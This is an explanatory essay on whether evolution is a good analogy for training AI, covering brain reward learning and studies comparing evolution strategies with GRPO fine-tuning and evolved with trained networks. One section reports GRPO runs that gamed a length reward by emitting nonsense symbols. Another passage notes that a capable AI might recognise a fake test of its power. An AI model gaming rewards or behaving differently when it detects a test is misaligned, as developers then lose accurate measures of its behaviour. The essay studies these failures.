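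People disagree about how much a newborn has yet to acquire. In the LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked why people compare the two processes. Byrnes answered that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He added that a rival school, which includes Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to that school. The more of a motive the genome specifies, the more directly selection is responsible for it, and the better the original argument works.

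### A taste for sugar at both levels

Sugar shows the different roles of selection and brain learning. In the foods our ancestors could find, such as fruit and honey, sweetness was a good sign of energy. Those who found sweetness rewarding tended to eat better and leave more descendants, so the genes involved spread. Over many generations, selection produced a sensor on the tongue and wiring that can turn its output into a reward without representing health or grandchildren.

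Evolution produced many intermediate rewards, for food, warmth, play, exploration and company, rather than rewarding reproduction directly. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains in Asterisk that a reward for reproduction would come far too late to shape an animal's behavior early in life. In Byrnes's model of the brain, which Marblestone describes, a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem issues the intermediate rewards, and a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, learns from them.

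Now a child eats ice cream for the first time. In the standard model of learning from reward, the brain moves its estimate of a food's value part of the way toward the reward it just received:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

If ice cream gives a reward of 1 and the learning rate is 0.3, the child's estimate of its value goes from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66. The child also learns that the freezer, the jingle of the van and the word itself predict ice cream. Twenty years later, the same person might plan a holiday around a famous gelato shop, even though no gene contains anything about gelato.

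To explain how a fixed circuit in the brainstem can respond to the *idea* of a gelato shop, Byrnes proposes that some circuits learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. One of them might receive input from many neurons in the cortex and keep the connections that help it predict a sweet taste. Merely thinking of the shop can then activate it. Marblestone finds supporting evidence in songbirds. Their dopamine neurons respond to how well a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, so the bird teaches itself using a standard it first had to learn. The details of Byrnes's theory are still far from confirmed.

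Adults can also decide to resist the reward for sweetness. Some give up sugar for their health, and others take drugs that reduce their appetite. So the reward strongly influences what people want but doesn't determine it.

In the ice cream case, the learning itself worked well, since the child got a reward for eating ice cream and came to like it. The mismatch was between the reward and genetic fitness, because sweetness had stopped being a reliable sign of good food. In AI, the equivalent is a gap between what developers intend and the reward they write. Pope's side can fairly say that the fix in this example is to stop rewarding the wrong thing, which selection could not do during a child's life. But developers would first have to notice that the reward was wrong.

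### The defenders' answer

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection and gradient descent differ, but they argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, that the differences make the outlook worse. Everything selection produced had to be encoded in a small genome. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and genes that make people genuinely care about their friends were a simple way to achieve that. Encoding all the situations in which betraying a friend would be advantageous would have taken far more genetic information. Our ancestors also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe.

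Gradient descent can instill an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it depends less on such shortcuts. On this account, a more precise training method could produce the same friendly behavior with less friendship behind it. According to the page, even training AIs in a simulated tribe of hunter-gatherers would not produce recognizable humans, and rerunning evolution from jellyfish almost certainly would not either.

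This argument leaves out lifetime learning. A small genome limits what children inherit, not what they learn afterward, and a brain has plenty of room for detailed rules about when lying is useful. Many people nevertheless come to dislike lying even when it would be safe, so a large capacity for learning evidently doesn't always produce strategic honesty.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that inherited feelings guide the child. *Human Values Are Contingent* offers a guess about how one of them arose. Human brains work in much the same way, so an early human could predict other people by using their own brain as a model. The brain didn't fully separate the feelings it imagined from its own, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain or body, so it has to learn about people from the outside. It could learn what a kind person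 would say without becoming kind, just as it can learn what a drunk person would say without getting drunk.

Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the role that Christian belief in the equality of souls played in ending most slavery, and they doubt that every possible cultural history would have led to universal moral concern. Such accidents are a reason to doubt that intelligent minds become kind automatically. They are weaker evidence that developers can't produce kindness on purpose, because neither evolution nor religious history was an attempt to make people kind to everyone.

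The two halves of the case are also in tension. Step 3 uses evolution as an example of what optimization does, while the supplement stresses how much evolution differs from gradient descent. The two are consistent if humans serve only to show that a mismatch is possible. But every difference the supplement adds makes human history a poorer guide to how large the mismatch would be in an AI.

### Dogs instead of humans

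Some critics of the book prefer a comparison with selective breeding. Breeders choose which behavior counts as success and much of the environment in which it appears, just as developers choose training data and rewards. In the wild, nobody intended a particular animal or checked whether selection was producing it. Judged by how they get along with people, dogs have turned out fairly well, and it would be odd to call them a failure because they don't try to have as many puppies as possible.

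Breeders and developers also control rewards in a way that parents can't. A child's brain can make cruelty or cheating feel good whatever the parents do, but developers can decide not to reward either.

The breeding comparison describes the developers' control better than it describes the mechanism. Breeding acts on genomes, and each puppy's brain must still do its own learning, so Pope's objection to the evolution analogy applies here too. Breeders also get traits they didn't intend, such as the breathing problems of many dogs selected for flat faces.

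Dogs have also stayed dependent on people, so nobody has seen what a friendly dog would do if it could redesign its home or its owner. Defenders of the evolution argument worry about a similar change, in which an AI goes from answering questions to having real power over its surroundings. Testing for this is hard because a capable AI might recognize that the power in the test was fake. Unlike dogs, humans have gained far more power over their surroundings, and modern eating habits show how this affected the old motive to eat.

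### What the brain's learning rule would change

If the cortex approximates gradients, a human lifetime would have a lot in common with the training of a language model. Both would adjust a vast number of connections, using signals that indicate roughly which way each should change, and both would combine a lot of prediction with a smaller amount of reward. Lifetime learning would also provide far more evidence than evolution does, because the human species evolved once, but billions of people have each learned from their own experiences with slightly different reward circuits.

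Some of that evidence is encouraging, because people's values are usually visibly related to what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving a dog, for example, rarely wants a world without dogs. But similar reward circuits also produce monks, gamblers and soldiers. Yudkowsky and Soares call such variety a bad sign for an engineer who needs the same result every time. Much of this variety presumably comes from different experiences, though, and developers can give every copy of a model the same training.

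Human learning also has its own version of step 3. If pressing a button would stimulate your reward circuits as strongly as possible but kill a member of your family, you would probably refuse, as most people would, because they care about the relative and not about the reward signal. An engineer who had tried to build a maximizer of that signal would therefore have failed. In an answer on LessWrong, Byrnes draws the general lesson that a system trained on a reward need not aim to maximize it, or even know what it is. If the cortex approximates gradients, this lesson applies to AI more directly than any lesson from contraception does. Pope's preferred comparison would then support part of the conclusion that Pope's opponents drew from evolution.

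If the cortex learns by rules much cruder than exact gradients, gradient training would not closely resemble either selection or human learning. Noise or bias in the cortex's rules might explain some of the variety in people's values, and perhaps some of their indifference to the reward signal itself. A network trained with exact gradients might then follow its reward more closely than people do. How people's values form over a lifetime would therefore be weaker evidence about a network's goals, for optimists and pessimists alike.

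Pope's objection to the evolution argument would mostly hold, because it depends on death erasing what a brain learned, whatever rule the brain used to learn it. Pope's proposal that human learning is a better guide than evolution would be weakened more. Yudkowsky and Soares would have further support for the claim that AIs are unlike anything that evolved, but less reason to expect AIs to repeat any particular human failing.

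The mouse recordings don't settle which case is real, since they tested only the signs of the teaching signals, not their sizes. Even if the cortex were proven to compute exact gradients, we still wouldn't know which quantity they are gradients of. The cortex might use them mainly to predict sights and sounds, while motives depend on the steering subsystem's rewards. Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This indirect evidence suggests that evolution specified the parts that issue rewards in more detail than the parts that learn from them.

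### A precise learner with a flawed reward

A small calculation shows how precision would affect the original argument. Suppose the reward for a food equals its sweetness. Fruit scores 0.6 and honey 0.9, and each improves genetic fitness by an amount equal to its score. A modern soft drink scores 1.0 but changes fitness by −0.2. A precise learner estimates every reward exactly and picks the food with the higher estimate. A noisy learner also picks the food with the higher estimate, but each estimate has a random error of typical size 0.3.

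| Choice | Average fitness gain, precise learner | Average fitness gain, noisy learner |
|---|---|---|
| Honey or fruit | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Soft drink or fruit | −0.20 | −0.06 |

With ancestral foods, the precise learner does better because it always picks honey, while the noisy learner picks fruit about a quarter of the time. When the soft drink is available, the precise learner does worse because it picks the drink every time, while the noisy learner sometimes picks fruit by mistake. Replacing a crude learning rule with an exact one would therefore make the sugar problem worse unless the reward also improved.

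Precision also makes a correction more effective. If someone lowers the drink's reward to −0.2 and both learners relearn it, the precise learner never picks the drink again, while the noisy one still picks it about 3% of the time. This gives developers an advantage over evolution, and it is probably the best reason for optimism in the comparison.

The calculation assumes that the learner values sweetness, because that is what the reward measures. But a learner that learned to value nourishment would make the same choices between fruit and honey and collect the same rewards. Even an exact gradient couldn't distinguish the two motives using those foods alone, just as it couldn't distinguish tripling from adding two when the only example input was 1. No one could have discovered from fruit and honey that the reward was flawed, either, because sweetness matched fitness perfectly in both.

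## One language model fine-tuned with evolution strategies and with gradients

Animals and neural networks differ in much more than their teaching signals, so comparing them can't show what a more precise signal does by itself. Fine-tuning, the further training of a network already trained on broad data, allows a cleaner comparison. Researchers can fine-tune two copies of one language model on the same task with the same reward, using evolution strategies (ES) for one and gradients for the other.

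### One round of ES

ES needs only a score for each version of the model. One round goes like this:

1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise, of typical size σ, to every weight in each copy.
2. Have each copy attempt the task, and give it a single score.
3. Turn the scores into z-scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Copies that did better than average now have positive scores, and the rest have negative ones.
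4. Multiply each copy's noise by its z-score, average the results, and move the original model a small step in that direction. Throw the copies away.

If εᵢ is copy i's noise before scaling by σ, Zᵢ is its z-score and α is the step size, the update is

change in weights = (α/N) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

On the two-weight network from earlier, the four possible nudges gave losses of 1.51, 2.33, 1.73 and 2.51. If the reward is the negative of the loss, the z-scores are 1.23, −0.76, 0.71 and −1.18. The average of the noise weighted by these scores is (0.24, 0.97), which is close to the 1-to-4 ratio in the true gradient. As in weight perturbation, even the copies that did worse than the original help find the direction.

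Leaving aside the z-scores, which mainly affect the length of the step, the average ES update is exactly the gradient of a smoothed reward. This is the average score of all the noisy copies one could make from the current weights θ:

J(θ) = average of R(θ + σε)

Picture the copies as a bell-shaped cloud around the current weights. Moving the center of the cloud slightly to the right makes copies on the right more common and copies on the left rarer, in proportion to their distance from the center. The average score therefore changes at the rate

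∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · average of [ε · R(θ + σε)]

and a round of ES estimates the right-hand side from N samples. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, point out that the smoothed reward has a gradient even when the reward itself jumps. Suppose the reward is 1 when a weight exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, and the weight is now 0.9. The ordinary gradient is zero, since a tiny change makes no difference. But if σ is 0.1, about 16% of the copies land above 1, and the smoothed reward has a slope of 2.4.

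The earliest version of ES, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues used the averaging version to train deep networks on games and simulated control tasks, and got results comparable to those of reinforcement learning.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the older approach of keeping or rejecting random mutations is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise when the mutations are very small. Averaging over many independent runs removes the noise and leaves only gradient descent. However, a developer releases a model from a single run, so that model still carries the effects of the noise.

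### Thirty noisy copies against policy gradients

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026, results first released in September 2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used ES to fine-tune every weight of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used 30 copies of the model per round, while earlier researchers had used populations of a thousand or more on far smaller networks.

The experiment compared evolution strategies (ES), which try out random changes to the weights, with the policy gradient methods GRPO and PPO, which try out random choices of words. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and a program scores the answers. Backpropagation then computes how every weight affects the probability of each token in those answers, and the update makes the above-average answers more likely. PPO works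 similarly but compares each answer's score with another network's estimate of the expected score.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must use arithmetic on a few given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The fourth column of scores shows the best result from any gradient method, including improved versions of GRPO that Qiu and colleagues added in a 2026 revision.

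| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (30 answers) | Best gradient method | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

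ES came first on every model with the same settings throughout, while the gradient methods needed separate tuning for each model. But the size of its lead depends a lot on which gradient method it is compared with and how well that method is implemented. In the first version of the paper, the lead was most striking on the smallest Qwen model, which PPO and GRPO had barely improved. A better implementation of GRPO closed nearly all of that gap. Averaged over the seven models, ES led GRPO by 15 points in the first version, and it now leads the best gradient method for each model by 7.

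### A reward that GRPO sometimes hacked

Qiu and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. For "Name one primary color", the reference answer was "Red", so any three characters would have received the maximum reward.

Some GRPO runs exploited this by producing short strings of nonsensical symbols. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well through a flaw in how success is measured instead of by doing the task. A large enough penalty on the KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's output probabilities had moved from those of the original model, stopped the hacking. None of the ES runs hacked the reward, even without this penalty.

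| Method | KL penalty | Average reward | Average KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | none |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | none |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | none |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | none |

ES scored about as well as GRPO, so it wasn't simply worse at pursuing the reward. Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GRPO chooses every token at random, so it has many chances to produce a nonsense symbol that earns a reward, which it then reinforces. Second, each copy in ES always writes its most probable answer, so a nonsense symbol can earn a reward only if random noise in the weights makes it the model's top choice.

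The other explanation is that ES optimizes the smoothed reward. Suppose a hack gets a reward of 1.0 when one weight is within 0.01 of a particular value and nothing otherwise, while honest answers get 0.9 over a wide range. With σ = 0.1, only 8% of the copies around the hack would get any reward. The smoothed reward would then be 0.08 for the hack and about 0.9 for honest answers, so ES would move toward honest answers. Smoothing protects only against narrow hacks. If a wide range of weights produced nonsense that got a reward of 1.0, the nonsense would also have a higher smoothed reward than honest answers.

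Both explanations are plausible, but Qiu and colleagues say they still lack direct evidence for the mechanism. The test covered one model, one flawed reward and four runs per setting. The averages also leave out the runs that hacked the reward, and GRPO's KL divergence varied so much between runs that the differences among its settings may mean little. A later conference poster by Qiu and colleagues describes the result more cautiously, as "less tendency to reward hacking".

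If the result holds up, evolution strategies, the less precise method, ended up closer to what the researchers wanted than GRPO did. Both methods used the same flawed reward, which gave "Red" the same score as three random symbols. The results differed because of where each method searched, and under another flawed reward that difference could easily favor GRPO.

### Why thirty copies are enough

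The alignment formula from earlier implies that 30 random trials should be far too few for a model with 7 billion weights. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation for a single ES update and find that the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement.

It improves anyway because most directions in weight space barely affect the reward. In their analysis, adding copies shrinks the random part of a step without increasing the expected useful part. Once the random part is too small to do noticeable harm, more copies bring almost no further gain. On small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement they measured from single updates leveled off at around 30 copies.

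Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that larger models need fewer copies. On grade-school math, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the reward by 0.035 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.003 for a 3-billion-parameter model.

Dailey and colleagues also noticed that in the later part of training, the original kept improving even though all 30 copies were usually worse than it. In a space with so many dimensions, random noise vectors have almost exactly the same length, so each copy loses nearly the same amount of performance from being noisy. Suppose the original scores 80, the noise lowers every copy's score by 6 points, and the direction of the noise adds or subtracts 1 point. The copies then score 73 or 75. Subtracting their average of 74 removes the shared loss and leaves the difference due to direction.

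With smaller noise, copies sometimes scored higher than the original, but training went worse because the differences between scores were mostly random. ES differs from natural selection here. A population that replaced its parent only with a fitter offspring, as in the 1965 method, would have stopped improving.

### A random walk of length 87

If 30 copies leave so much random movement in each step, the final model should be very far from where it started. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) measured this distance after fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with ES and GRPO on four tasks, using 200 training examples for each task.

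| Task | Before | GRPO | ES, 100 rounds | ES, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Math problems | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

The accuracies are similar, although ES used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 rounds and 11 times as much for 300. ES changed the weights much more. After training on Countdown, the distance from the original model, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, was 87.28 for ES and 1.00 for GRPO. GRPO left 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 4% for ES.

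A short derivation predicts the larger number. Suppose the reward doesn't depend on the weights at all, so the z-scores are unrelated to the noise. For a single weight, each εᵢ has variance 1, and the squares of the z-scores always add up to N. The sum Σ Zᵢεᵢ then has variance N. Multiplying the sum by α/N multiplies its variance by α²/N², so one round moves the weight by an amount with variance α²/N. A model with d weights moves by an expected squared distance of d times that. Because the steps are independent, their squared lengths add up, and after T rounds

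expected squared distance = α²Td/N

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and T = 100 on a model with d ≈ 4 billion. The formula gives 0.00075² × 100 × 4,000,000,000 / 30 = 7,500, and the square root is 86.6. They then continued training the same models on the other three tasks, for another 100 rounds of ES each:

| Tasks so far | Formula | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
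| 2 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the task is Countdown or chemistry, so one can predict how far ES will move a model without knowing the reward. Random rewards would have moved the model about as far.

The model learned anyway because, as in weight perturbation with small steps, the useful movement adds up while the random movement mostly cancels. Each round contributes at most about α in the useful direction, so 100 rounds contribute at most 0.075. The random movement grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the ratio of random to useful movement falls from more than 11,000 after one round to about 1,200 after a hundred. Because the random part is still much larger, the ES and GRPO changes are almost at right angles, with a cosine of around 0.0001.

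Despite this, the two solutions are connected. When Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of the ES and GRPO models in various proportions, the blends were about as accurate as the two originals, or more accurate. If the two-weight network had a third weight with no effect on the output, gradient descent would leave it at 0 and ES might let it drift to 5, but every value in between would work equally well. Most of the distance between the two language models seems to be of this kind, at least for accuracy on these tasks.

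### Does the drift make models forget?

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, argue that the drift damages abilities the model already had. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a commonsense test unrelated to the puzzle. Its HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10% from its best level under ES but stayed stable under GRPO. ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

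Abdi and colleagues found GRPO slightly ahead of ES on nearly every task, including Countdown, which conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' results. The Llama 1B results help explain why. ES solved about 15% of the Countdown puzzles in one study and 17% in the other. But GRPO solved 38% in Abdi and colleagues' study, while no gradient method solved more than 15% in Qiu and colleagues' study. For this model at least, the disagreement comes from how well each group got GRPO to work.

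The other conflict is about side effects. Qiu and colleagues had taken the low KL divergence of their ES models as a sign that the models kept their existing abilities, but they measured it only on the kind of question they were training on. Hoy and colleagues also found that ES changed the output probabilities less than GRPO did when they trained and tested on Countdown, but ES changed them more on other tasks. Across three repetitions, the drift on other tasks averaged 53% of the drift on the trained task under ES and 23% under GRPO. The ES figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. After all four tasks, ES had lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO had raised it slightly. ES improved the score on a test of following instructions, and GRPO lowered it.

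Training length seems to matter a great deal. In the Abdi study, the model had nearly stopped improving at Countdown after 200 rounds but kept losing accuracy on HellaSwag. The z-scores can explain this, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps the step the same length however little the copies' scores differ. ES therefore moves the model just as far each round when there is little left to learn. GRPO's movement leveled off within about 50 steps. Hoy and colleagues likewise found that 300 rounds per task badly damaged what the model had learned on earlier tasks, but 100 rounds mostly didn't.

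Ba and colleagues dispute that large drift has to cause forgetting. They trained four models on larger sets of math problems, and ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. The ES change was 2% to 4% of the overall size of the weights. Performance on other tasks mostly held up, and they attribute the earlier result to overfitting to a small training set. They could also undo most of the smaller weight changes before accuracy on the trained task fell noticeably, so those changes had done little for the task.

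Distance in weight space is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. But the evidence of forgetting is hard to dismiss, since two groups found some forgetting in different models, and Ba and colleagues themselves worry that repeated training could have inconsistent effects.

### Cheaper noise and larger populations

Adding separate noise to billions of weights in every copy is slow. EGGROLL, a method from Sarkar and colleagues, avoids this by multiplying two thin tables of random numbers to make the noise for each table of weights. In the simplest version, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. This severely limits the kind of change each copy can test, but averaging over many copies removes the limit.

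This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. Sarkar and colleagues report results competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. They also trained a small language model from scratch using only whole-number arithmetic, with populations of up to 1,048,576. The model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network trained by backpropagation, but that network had a different architecture and used a basic form of gradient descent. They found that training from scratch needed large populations, unlike the fine-tuning that Qiu and colleagues did with a population of 30.

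Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, extended the method to models with 14 billion parameters. Their version tests each random direction once instead of twice, and at that size it beat EGGROLL by 8 percentage points on two math tests given the same running time. They calculated that this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance for a table 4,096 weights wide. But the average update is no longer exactly the gradient of the smoothed reward, and they constructed an example in which it pushes the weights away from the best solution. The error vanishes when the reward is a quadratic function of the weights, and it evidently did little harm in their experiments.

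### Traits that the reward doesn't measure

The Countdown reward measures only arithmetic. Suppose the model learned to flatter people in earlier training, and this doesn't affect its puzzle scores. In the ideal case, the gradient has no component that changes how much the model flatters, so gradient training leaves the flattery as it was. Under ES, the flattery drifts and is as likely to get stronger as weaker. Neither method corrects it, and both models score about 75% on Countdown.

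The random-walk formula also gives the size of such a drift. If flattery depends on a single direction in weight space, 100 rounds with the settings of Hoy and colleagues would typically move the model by α√(T/N), or 0.0014, in that direction. Movement in the rewarded direction could reach 0.075, about 55 times as much. So chance alone probably wouldn't reverse a particular trait unless the trait was unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. Broad abilities are at greater risk, because they depend on many weights staying roughly right and almost any large random change makes them slightly worse. The drop in general knowledge is consistent with this, but none of these experiments measured anything like a motive.

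A KL penalty would limit the drift by keeping the model close to its original behavior, as it did when it stopped GRPO from producing nonsense, but it would also preserve the flattery.

In practice, gradient training also affects traits that nobody meant to change, because they share weights with something the reward measures. When Hoy and colleagues used GRPO to train on chemistry, the effect on the reading task was tiny in two repetitions and huge in the third. Ba and colleagues found a more regular side effect. They let models attempt each problem 32 times and counted a success if any attempt was right. After GRPO training on grade-school math, the models usually did worse on this measure than before training, although they were better at solving a problem in a single attempt. GRPO had made the models' most common answers more likely and rarer correct answers less likely. ES mostly avoided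 this narrowing. A developer who knows about the narrowing can check for it in every model trained with GRPO, but the random part of ES's drift differs from run to run, so each new model trained with ES would need its own tests.

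## Networks that draw the same picture, one evolved and one trained

ES and GRPO produced language models with similar scores, although the two methods had moved the weights in almost unrelated directions. We can't tell from the scores whether the models also work differently inside, and nobody can inspect billions of weights one by one. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks small enough to inspect neuron by neuron.

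Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the center and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behavior. Plotting one hidden neuron's activity at every pixel gives another picture, which shows what that neuron contributes.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutated the networks that generated them to make the next 15. The networks started small and grew, because mutations could add neurons and connections as well as change weights. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and nobody had to aim for a particular image. Visitors found thousands of interesting images,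 including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

To make a gradient-trained counterpart, Kumar and colleagues rearranged each evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random numbers and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The resulting pictures looked the same as the originals. The evolved weights would have been a perfect solution for the trained network, but gradient descent found a different one.

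### One weight at a time

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only in the final picture.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture, which can reveal differences between networks that produce the same output. As a simpler example, a network that computes y = |x|, a V-shaped graph, could multiply the distance from zero by one shared weight, or it could use a separate weight for each arm of the V. Adjusting the shared weight changes the steepness of both arms together, but adjusting one of the separate weights makes the V lopsided.

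| Picture | Changing one weight in the evolved network | Changing one weight in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | can open the mouth or make the skull wink | distorts the skull and usually breaks its symmetry |
| Butterfly | changes both wings together | often breaks the symmetry |
| Apple | can swing the stem around the top of the apple | can change the stem along with the apple's size |

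Kumar and colleagues call the evolved networks' structure a *unified factored representation*, in which the network encodes each regularity once and reuses it (unified) and keeps independent features separate (factored). They call the opposite a *fractured entangled representation*, in which the network encodes one regularity in several disconnected pieces (fractured) and mixes features that should be independent (entangled).

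A trained network might be just as orderly but spread each feature over many neurons, in which case changing one weight at a time could hide that order. To check this, Kumar and colleagues also changed groups of weights in random directions. The evolved network's skull still varied in an orderly way, while the trained network's skull still lost its shape.

### Human taste and a fixed target

Kumar and colleagues studied three pictures from tiny networks, judging them mostly by eye. They chose which weight changes to display, though they published the full set. The pictures are also among the site's notable successes, so they may come from unusually well-organized networks.

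The ways the two networks were produced differ in much more than the search algorithm. Picking one picture out of 15 supplies at most 3.9 bits, far less than a gradient, yet it led to the tidier network. But people chose which variants to develop, which makes Picbreeder more like dog breeding than natural selection, and many people like symmetry. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later mutations could build on the symmetry.

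Gradient descent also had a fixed target, while Picbreeder had none. In a 2011 experiment cited by Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks toward Picbreeder images, and the resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals. This suggests that the lack of a target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradients, although bloat doesn't prove that a network's structure is fractured. Earle, Kumar and colleagues reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). A system like theirs could supply many more networks and help isolate the effect of human taste.

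### Tidier networks from gradient descent

Changing the wiring reduced the disorder in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026). If exact gradients were the cause, changing the wiring or the loss shouldn't help much. Do, Shah and colleagues kept an evolved network's pattern of connections, drew new random values for the other weights and trained the network with gradients. Many of its neurons then produced symmetric patterns, though the result was fragile and less orderly than the evolved network.

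They also started from a dense trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Three standard pruning methods did not have this effect, so the result depended on which connections remained as well as how many. The best network depth also differed from picture to picture.

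To score a network, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. A weight that had no effect on the picture would also pass this test, so the score partly measures robustness rather than organization.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. They added a second network that compresses the first network's neural activity into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is added to the first network's loss, which penalizes irregular activity. Some of the butterfly networks trained this way had much more regular neurons, but the result depended on the random starting weights, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly less accurate.

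So gradient descent can produce tidier networks when something in the loss favors them. Because the original loss measured only the picture, its gradient, though exact, contained no information about how the network should be organized inside.

### The same picture, but different forgetting

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley, two of the original authors, tested whether a network's internal structure affects its behavior. They fine-tuned evolved and trained skull networks to open and then close the mouth, 30 times over, using only the part of the picture around the mouth. The rest of the evolved skull stayed largely intact, while the trained skull gradually degraded.

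The evolved networks forgot less on all four changes of this kind, which also included altering the butterfly's colors and removing the apple's stem. They lost this advantage when the task was to paint an X on one side of the skull, which didn't fit the network's structure.

These tests favored the evolved networks because Lehman and Stanley had made the target pictures by varying one of the evolved network's own weights. They therefore tried new targets from an image-editing model. The evolved skull network eventually did better on two of them, a smaller nose and a different open mouth, but not every target worked equally well.

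Two further experiments make it more likely that structure was the cause. Training an ordinary butterfly network to have symmetric neurons reduced its later forgetting by 47%, while training it to have the wrong symmetry increased forgetting. Lehman and Stanley also added spare neurons to the evolved networks, and the more they added, the more the networks forgot. The spare neurons had almost no effect on what the networks drew at first, but they gave fine-tuning more ways to disturb the pictures.

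### Guess and check

Other researchers have argued that the search method matters little, at least for how well a network handles new examples. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues studied a search that fills a network with random weights, checks whether the network fits the training data, and starts over if it doesn't. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), the networks that fit the training data also generalized to test data. The method is practical only for very small training sets. If a random network's answer to each yes-or-no example were an independent coin flip, fitting ten examples would take about a thousand guesses and fitting fifty would take about 10¹⁵.

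Chris Mingard and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for larger problems in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They estimated how often gradient training ends at each function that fits the training data, and how often random weights produce the same function. The two probabilities were strongly correlated. They concluded that gradient descent "is not itself the primary source of inductive bias". Inductive bias is the preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well. They also noted smaller differences that depended on the optimizer.

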